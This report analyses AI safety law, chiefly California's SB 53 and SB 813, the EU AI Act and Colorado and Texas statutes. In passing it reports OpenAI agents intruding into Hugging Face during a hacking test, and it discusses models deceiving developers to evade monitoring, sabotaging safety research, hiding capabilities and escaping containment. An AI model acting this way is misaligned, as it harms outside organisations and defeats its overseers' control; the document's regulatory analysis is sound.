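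Governments encouraged companies to publish safety frameworks almost from the start. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

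The pledge had no legal force. But sixteen companies had now promised to adopt a practice that a few had started, and legislators could see what those companies thought a framework should contain.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have made developers write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer could have broken the law while following its own protocol. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers would also have had to take steps to prevent others from misusing their models.

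The bill capped the penalty for a first offence at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for repeat offences at 30 per cent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the cheapest the bill covered, the caps were $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that developers should have safety protocols, but objected that the bill singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then commissioned advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

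The working group published its report in June 2025, recommending public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models. In discussing whistleblowers, the group pointed out that a company might release a model without following its own safety policy and break no existing law. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until July, when he added a duty to publish a safety protocol. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the final statute as adopting key elements of the group's report.

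### What legislators took from the companies

The California Legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice". It said it was making the reports compulsory because not all developers reported consistently or fully enough.

Better evidence of how the companies' documents changed the bill comes from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on 16 July. The staff noted that the draft covered testing procedures and safeguards but not capability thresholds. They quoted Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's account of o3 and o4-mini, both of which the working group had cited. Each company had explained risk by comparing its models with a threshold. The staff called such thresholds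 "ubiquitous" in the industry, and Wiener agreed to amend the bill to require them.

On 7 July, Anthropic proposed that transparency rules apply only to developers above a certain size, and mentioned annual revenue of $100 million. Nine days later, in the same analysis, the committee proposed a $100 million threshold for SB 53 and cited Anthropic's proposal as a source for the figure. The governor's expert working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The legislature followed Anthropic's published proposal instead, although it later raised the figure to $500 million.

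Anthropic supported the bill, writing that the requirements would "formalize practices" that the company and many other developers already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Its letter is reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September.

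The table compares the final statute with what companies had already written or promised.

| Subject | Before SB 53 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro: it "passed our early warning alert threshold" | The framework must cover "Defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk | Copied, but each developer still chooses the level |
| Safeguards | OpenAI required adequate safeguards before releasing a model rated "High" | The framework must cover "Applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" | Weakened: the statute does not itself forbid release |
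| Halting development | A promise in the Seoul commitments and a condition in eight of the twelve frameworks METR compared | No equivalent | Left out |
| Reports on each model | Anthropic published "comprehensive system cards that document model capabilities and limitations" | Summaries of risk assessments, which may form part of "a system card or model card" | Copied and made compulsory |
| Changing the framework | Developers could amend it when they liked | They must publish "a justification for that modification within 30 days" | Added, though no official has to approve the change |
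| Accuracy | General consumer law applied | No "materially false or misleading statement" about compliance | Added, with an exception for good faith |

The evidence of influence is strong for the thresholds and the revenue test, because the draft changed and the committee explained why. It is weaker for the general idea of a framework, because METR had proposed the idea before the companies adopted it and SB 1047 already contained a version.

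### What SB 53 requires

The statute applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It requires a framework only from "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading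 its developer's or user's control. A developer could comply without mentioning suicide or delusions, which most of the injury suits over ChatGPT concern.

A large frontier developer has these main duties:

- Framework: it must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a document describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally.
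- Changes: it must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- Model reports: when it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the part that outside evaluators played and what else it did to follow the framework.
- Internal use: it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.
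- Honesty: it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model, including its intended uses, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The honesty rule is easier on developers than the UCL because it excuses statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This gives the attorney general another reason to prefer the older UCL, even for statements about a safety framework.

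#### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Few incidents are likely to qualify. The July draft had counted a loss of control that damaged property, but in the final statute a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. The intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED, but there are no reports that it injured anyone. OpenAI might have had to report it under the July wording if the intrusion damaged Hugging Face's property.

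One other category might still apply. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. The agents were in a test of hacking ability, which is arguably a different kind of test. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law", and they mentioned consumer protection law first (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

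#### Penalties

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can be penalised for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties but no penalty for breaching them.

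For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is 0.005 per cent of that revenue:

$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.00005

The company earns that much in about 26 minutes, so the fine is equivalent to $5 for someone earning $100,000 a year. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, but the statute does not specify how to count them. For example, skipping one required test on four models might count as one violation or four.

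Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. A private plaintiff might try to enforce the statute through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) instead. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a similar UCL claim based on a federal banking law that private parties could not enforce directly. No court appears to have decided whether a UCL claim can be based on SB 53.

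To help the attorney general find violations, SB 53 protects employees who report them, but this new protection covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but the final law does not protect an outside tester who reports that a company has ignored its framework.

### A duty that the developer writes

SB 53 lets each developer decide, in its own framework, how dangerous a model must be before it needs safeguards and how strong those safeguards must be. The state can then penalise the developer for not following its framework. The legal duty therefore differs from company to company, and a company can change its own duty by publishing a new version of its framework.

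Suppose Company A promises to run a named set of hacking tests on every new model. It also promises that an outside team will approve the safeguards before it releases any model that passes more than a fifth of them. Company B promises to assess cyber risk by methods it considers appropriate and to apply proportionate safeguards. Both companies then release a powerful model after a week of hurried testing and no outside review. Company A has broken the law if its model passed more than a fifth of the tests, but Company B probably hasn't, even though it was no more careful.

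A company's lawyers would notice this difference when they next revised its framework. Deception law already gives them a reason to avoid specific claims about safety, and SB 53 gives them a reason to avoid specific promises. SB 53 does still require a large developer to publish a framework.

The legislature had considered two remedies for vague drafting and dropped both. Under the July draft, developers had to describe their practices "in specific detail", a phrase that is missing from the final text. The committee had also proposed annual independent audits from 2030. The auditors would have checked whether the company had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its safety practices. The September analysis lists the removal of the audits among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. (California has since passed separate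 laws on independent verification and auditors.)

The legislature added the words "comply with", which were not in the July draft's main duty. This change made it clearer that a developer must follow its framework, though the final version is less clear than the draft about how much detail the framework must contain.

Even so, a developer cannot safely publish whatever it likes. The framework has to address all ten subjects, and the attorney general could argue that a document with no identifiable threshold does not comply. Several companies had also published fairly detailed frameworks before the law took effect. To weaken them, those companies would have to remove promises publicly and explain why, and business customers may object if the reasons are poor. How far these constraints restrain companies depends mostly on whether the attorney general is willing to challenge a vague framework,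 and there is no public sign that he has done so.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned what a developer's framework meant. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as the company's first launch of a model it was treating as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations.

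According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had added safeguards against people misusing the model, which a High rating required. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests and required some users to verify their identity. The dispute was about different safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argued that the High rating also triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It conceded that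 the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as a theory of risk, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of its goal after an hour would struggle to steal a copy of itself or sabotage a research project. The reading is harder to reconcile with the rest of the disputed version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. When OpenAI announced that version in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it listed long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning it was still developing ways to measure it. On OpenAI's reading, it had made an important safeguard depend on a capability it could not yet measure properly. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive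 test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

Before any dispute arose, at least one outside reader had understood the framework differently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered one class of safeguards, and the document as not "much of a commitment".

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI said its proxy tests and internal Safety Advisory Group supported its conclusion. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The system card reports that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That makes it harder to confidently deny that the model could pursue a plan of its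 own for that long, but it doesn't prove that it could, since experts had set the tasks.

Neither the Midas Project nor Encode is a neutral observer. Both supported SB 53, and OpenAI had subpoenaed staff at both groups in its litigation with Elon Musk. The groups called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was preserving evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. But their argument relies mainly on documents OpenAI published, so anyone can check it.

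If the case went to court, a judge would have to decide how to read an unclear framework. California courts can interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and OpenAI drafted this framework. But a framework is not a contract, and courts are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking a rule that did not give fair notice of what it required. The fair notice argument is weaker when the company wrote the rule itself, and accepting it would let developers benefit from writing unclear frameworks.

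SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but not for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The clarification in the system card also has limited value. If it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI's obligations stayed the same. If it changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, but the new version shouldn't excuse a release that had already broken the old one.

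The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it had not announced a finding or penalty. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

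### New York, Illinois and Congress

The New York legislature passed its own bill on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It also required developers to write a safety protocol but was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had.

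Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and added an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office could be more important than the deadline, because developers will still write their own frameworks, but specialised officials will read them and can compare them with one another.

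Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act can both be judged by how much they add to the duties that developers write for themselves. Requiring the framework to cover more subjects would add little, because a company can describe its approach to twenty subjects as vaguely as to ten. A bill adds much more if it sets a minimum standard that the developer cannot lower, or gives someone outside the company the information and authority to check its work.

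A federal act could also replace parts of California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even without preemption, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to meet its California reporting duty by following the federal standard, and if it did, breaking that standard would violate SB 53.

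### Proof that a duty is feasible, or a low ceiling

There are two common explanations for why legislators turned these voluntary frameworks into law. The more favourable one is that the companies showed that a duty was practical. A developer that already publishes capability thresholds can hardly tell legislators that setting them is impossible. The committee used the companies' documents this way when it added thresholds to the bill, and Anthropic made much the same argument in its letter. SB 53 also became law a year after SB 1047 failed, which suggests that requiring what companies already do is easier than imposing a new standard.

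The less favourable explanation is that the industry kept the law weak by defining what a reasonable duty looks like. SB 53 is less demanding than many of the frameworks it was based on, because it contains no condition for halting development. It requires developers to follow any such condition in their own frameworks, but they are free to remove it.

In the legislative record, company documents help to explain what SB 53 contains, but most of the evidence about what it lacks suggests lobbying. Between July and September 2025, the legislature removed the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential and narrowed the definition of an incident. The committee attributed these changes to opponents' concerns. Trade associations still objected that the final penalty was excessive for a paperwork error. They would presumably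 have opposed stricter terms even if no company had published a framework.

SB 1047 suggests that company frameworks did not keep California from passing a stronger law. Companies had already published frameworks by 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, which was much stricter than the 2025 law. Newsom vetoed it, and his stated reasons were about evidence and the bill's focus on large models. Without the frameworks, the most likely result in 2025 was probably no law.

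The critics have better evidence from New York. Its legislature had approved higher penalties and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor and legislators then moved the law closer to California's. By then, the industry could cite California's statute as the reasonable model for other states. SB 53 also prevents California cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

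SB 53's duties, however, apply in addition to those under other laws, and the legislature wrote in its findings that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". A developer that follows a weak framework can still be liable for negligence if its model injures someone.

The requirements may also become stricter. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that the change could also hinder its competitors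 and help OpenAI reassure regulators and investors.

Both motives are plausible, and the proposal may be good whatever OpenAI's reasons. Monitoring is a fixed cost that a large company can bear more easily than a small one, although SB 53's revenue threshold would protect the smallest competitors if the legislature applied the new duty only to large developers. The proposal would correct a weakness in the current law by requiring developers to monitor their tests whether or not they had promised to in their frameworks.

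## Standards and codes that create a legal presumption or a defence

A legislature can reward a developer for following a standard as well as penalise it for breaking one. A statute can make it easier for a developer that followed a named standard to show that it obeyed the law, or can shield it from liability for an injury altogether. Such a standard has much more force than industry custom, which a jury can reject, and whoever writes it gains some of the legislature's power.

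### Four kinds of legal benefit

Suppose a developer follows a published standard for containing AI agents during tests. An agent escapes anyway, by a route the standard's drafters had not considered, and damages equipment at a hospital. A regulator investigates the developer, and the hospital sues it for $3 million. The outcome depends on which benefit the statute gives developers who follow the standard, such as a legal presumption or a defence.

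| Benefit | What the developer must prove | What the other side must prove | Result if the developer was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | That it followed the standard | The regulator must show that the developer still fell short of the legal requirement, or that the standard does not cover the point | The regulator can still act, and the hospital's claim is a separate matter |
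| Rebuttable presumption of care | That it followed the standard | The hospital must produce evidence that the developer was careless all the same | The hospital can still win |
| Affirmative defence | Every condition of the defence, such as following the standard and correcting the fault | The hospital must prove negligence in the usual way | The developer wins if it proves the defence |
| Full immunity | That the protection covers it | The hospital must show that an exception applies, such as intentional harm | The developer wins, usually before trial |

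A hospital suing an AI developer already has to prove negligence, so a rule that the court should presume reasonable care until it hears contrary evidence changes little if the hospital has a good expert witness. The presumption matters more when the statute demands unusually strong evidence to rebut it, or when the developer holds all the records.

An affirmative defence helps the developer more than a presumption does, because a hospital that sues can prove that the developer was careless and still lose. But the developer has to prove the defence, and may fail if it kept poor records of its tests. A defence with a single easy condition, such as holding a certificate, gives the developer something close to immunity.

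### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The European Union has relied on presumptions of conformity since the 1980s to regulate products such as toys and machinery. Legislators set broad safety requirements, and private standards bodies work out the technical detail. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, to write a standard. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard can then claim the presumption.

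Article 40 of the AI Act extends this method to general-purpose models and to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a developer that followed a standard on record-keeping would still have to show that its system was accurate. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create the presumption by itself, because the presumption applies only to standards referenced in the Official Journal.

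Companies may ignore a harmonised standard and show compliance in another way, but this can be expensive. Under Article 43, the maker of a high-risk biometric system may assess its own compliance if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system.

### How EU judges treat privately written standards

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), decided in 2016, concerned a builder who had used stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The builder paid for the repairs and sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how a harmonised standard for such stone affected the claim.

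The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard and published its reference, and following it had legal effects. But the court held that the presumption did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality. The presumption existed to let products circulate freely within the EU, and national law governed a buyer's rights against a seller.

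By the same reasoning, a European developer could satisfy the regulator by following a harmonised standard and still lose to the hospital in a national court. *James Elliott* concerned construction products and a contract, so judges could distinguish it. But Article 40 also limits its presumption to the AI Act's own requirements, so it is hard to read as a defence to a compensation claim.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026.

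In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled for the organisations. It held that the standards were part of EU law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them to let people check whether a product met the law's requirements. The court did not decide whether copyright protects such standards.

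The ruling should help anyone who wants to know what a company means when it says its hiring software conforms to a harmonised standard, but it probably doesn't help someone who wants a free copy of a commercial standard that has no such role in EU law.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Article 56 requires the EU's AI Office to encourage such codes. Independent experts drafted the current Code with contributions from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires their developers to write a safety framework, much as SB 53 does in California.

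More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by the beginning of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

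Signing the Code brings a weaker legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. The AI Act mentions a presumption of conformity only for the standard, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main benefit is practical, because the Commission said in guidelines from July 2025 that it would focus on checking whether signatories were following the Code. Companies that had not signed could expect more requests for information and would have to explain how their own measures met the law. The Commission suggested that they compare those measures with the Code and explain any gaps.

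The Code therefore influences Meta too. Meta can use a different method, but if it follows the Commission's suggestion, it will have to justify that method against the Code, which it declined to sign. Even a non-signatory with unusually good safeguards may find this laborious, because its staff must explain why each departure from the Code is adequate, while a signatory's staff can cite the relevant measure.

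Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. When the European Commission sets a fine, it must consider any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The guidelines treat these commitments as a possible reason for a lower fine. Article 101 itself is neutral, so the Commission could conceivably also impose a higher fine on a company that promised a specific safeguard and never introduced it.

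The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It had said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall a model. No fine had been widely reported by October 2026, which is unsurprising because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

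### Late standards and the delay of the high-risk rules

The rules on high-risk systems were supposed to apply from August 2026. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to deliver the supporting standards by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards as a main reason. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

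The standards were optional, and the AI Act did not make its duties depend on them. A company could have worked out its own way of meeting the requirements. But without the standards, many companies had no clear idea of what would be enough, and officials accepted this as a reason to postpone the law.

The delay had other causes besides the missing standards. Many companies wanted less regulation, and some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission could also have written its own technical rules under Article 41, which carry the same presumption. Still, the episode shows that when legislators leave the detail to private committees, and some committee members work for companies that benefit from delay, the law can be late even if nobody deliberately slows the work down.

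### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado was the first American state to pass a general AI statute that gave firms a defence for following the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The 2024 act covered high-risk systems, which help make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems.

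Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company could claim a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if it complied with specified provisions of the act. For example, a developer had to give its customers the information they needed to assess the system's impact. According to the session law, the developer's presumption applied in enforcement actions by the attorney general (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

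The other protection was an affirmative defence that relied on outside standards. According to IRMI, a publisher of reference works on insurance and risk, the company had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework that the act or the attorney general designated.

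The Colorado defence was much narrower than a rule that protects anyone with a certificate. For example, a bank with an ISO certificate whose lending model rejected too many applicants from one ethnic group would have needed to find the discrimination through one of the listed methods and correct it. If the bank learned of the problem from the attorney general, it would have had no defence.

No court ever tested it. The legislature postponed the duties until 30 June 2026, and in April 2026 xAI challenged the act in federal court, partly on free speech grounds. According to National Law Review, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that paused enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before the original duties took effect.

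The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It removes the duty of reasonable care, the requirement to run a risk-management programme, and the affirmative defences. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, argues that losing the defences matters less than it might seem because the new duties are clearer. A company can more easily prove that it sent a notice to a rejected applicant than that it took reasonable care, since nobody can be sure what reasonable care requires. But companies that adopted the NIST framework partly to qualify for the defence now have one less reason to keep it.

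### The Texas defence

One protection in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, is a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". A company can benefit from it without following any standard. The presumption is of limited use, however, because the main prohibitions on private companies concern intentional conduct, such as developing a system intended to encourage suicide, and a company that was merely careless has probably not broken them.

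The other protection prevents a court from holding a defendant liable if the defendant discovers its own violation in one of several ways. Testing qualifies, including attempts by the company's own staff to make the system misbehave, as does feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. An internal review qualifies only if the defendant substantially complies with the latest NIST profile on generative AI or another recognised risk-management framework. Complying with the NIST profile is therefore not a complete defence, because a company that never finds the violation gets no protection from this clause. A company that finds it through testing is protected whether or not it follows the profile.

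Colorado required the company to cure the violation as a condition of the defence. In Texas, a separate rule requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and bars the suit if the company corrects the violation in that time, documents the correction and changes its internal policies where necessary.

These protections apply only when the attorney general sues under the Texas act. Private individuals cannot sue under it. In the earlier example, a Texas hospital would bring an ordinary negligence claim. The developer could offer its compliance with the NIST profile as evidence of care but could not use the statutory defence.

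The Texas Legislature tied the defence to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so it doesn't depend on an obsolete text. But if NIST weakened the profile, companies in Texas could qualify for the defence by doing less, without the Legislature voting on the change.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered much broader protection than either of these. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage caused by the certified system, except a claim for intentional misconduct.

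The staff analysis in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and gave an example. A company buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the developer or the company, because the application was certified at the time of the accident.

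McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used due care. A plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. Since plaintiffs already needed such evidence to prove negligence, the change removed most of the defence's benefit to the developer. Unlike the defence, the presumption did not protect other companies that used the system.

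Later amendments removed the presumption too. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption of care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The clause adds little to existing law, because a court could already admit a competent audit as evidence of care. It does make it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the jury should not hear about the audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that an audit may give a company "some protection", but says the clause's exact meaning is unclear. That suggestion is reasonable if "protection" means helpful evidence rather than a shield from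 liability.

An audit might even help the plaintiff. Under the companion law, AB 1405, an auditor must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and how to remedy any deficiencies. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. If the report recommended tighter containment and the developer ignored the advice, the hospital's lawyers would have strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

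SB 813 also doesn't make a company liable merely for failing to follow one of the bill's standards, and it doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, feared that companies would still feel obliged to get audits in case they were sued. It asked the legislature to add that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final text does not include this provision, so a plaintiff can still argue that a careful developer would have commissioned an audit, especially if its rivals had done so.

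The alliance also objected that nobody could tell which standards the clause covers. SB 813 refers to standards "identified under this chapter" but does not specify who identifies them or how. A judge may have to decide which standards qualify before deciding whether the clause applies.

### Registered auditors and voluntary audits

AB 1405 limits who may carry out audits needed to comply with California law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and that only those on the register may conduct these audits from that date. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or take on work if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, called independent verification organisations, for auditors that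 can demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risk.

Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and the legislature had already dropped compulsory audits from SB 53. California has therefore begun to organise a profession of AI auditors before making much of their work compulsory. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework".

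Newsom may want to go further. On 18 September he issued an executive order that brought much of the work forward to 2027 and asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether verification organisations should work inside the leading developers' offices and check their safety frameworks. Such a duty would make the voluntary tier far more important than the litigation clause does.

### The case for and against safe harbours

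The best argument for a safe harbour is that it can make precise standards attractive to developers. Under negligence and deception law, a developer has reason to avoid specific promises because plaintiffs can use them against it. If running a named test gave a developer a legal defence, it would have reason to support a clear definition of that test and keep good records of the results. It would also know roughly what the law required before releasing a model, which it could otherwise learn only from a jury after somebody had been hurt.

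Supporters of the original SB 813 also made the usual argument for soft law, that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than traditional agencies.

The Senate committee's staff thought the reward would weaken the incentive to take care after certification. Suppose a certified developer discovers a flaw that would cost $2 million to repair. Leaving it in place would cause expected losses of $5 million. A developer that had to compensate every victim would make the repair. With full immunity, it would save $2 million by doing nothing. The effect of a weaker protection depends on how far it reduces the victims' chance of winning. If they would win half the time, the developer can expect to pay

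0.5 × $5 million = $2.5 million

and the repair is still worthwhile. If their chance falls below 40 per cent, the repair costs more than the developer expects to pay.

The staff warned that certification bodies would compete for developers' business and might lower their standards to attract it. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the protection was unnecessary because a company that follows a good standard can already tell the court so. They also argued that a company should not be able to take away its victims' right to compensation by following a bad standard.

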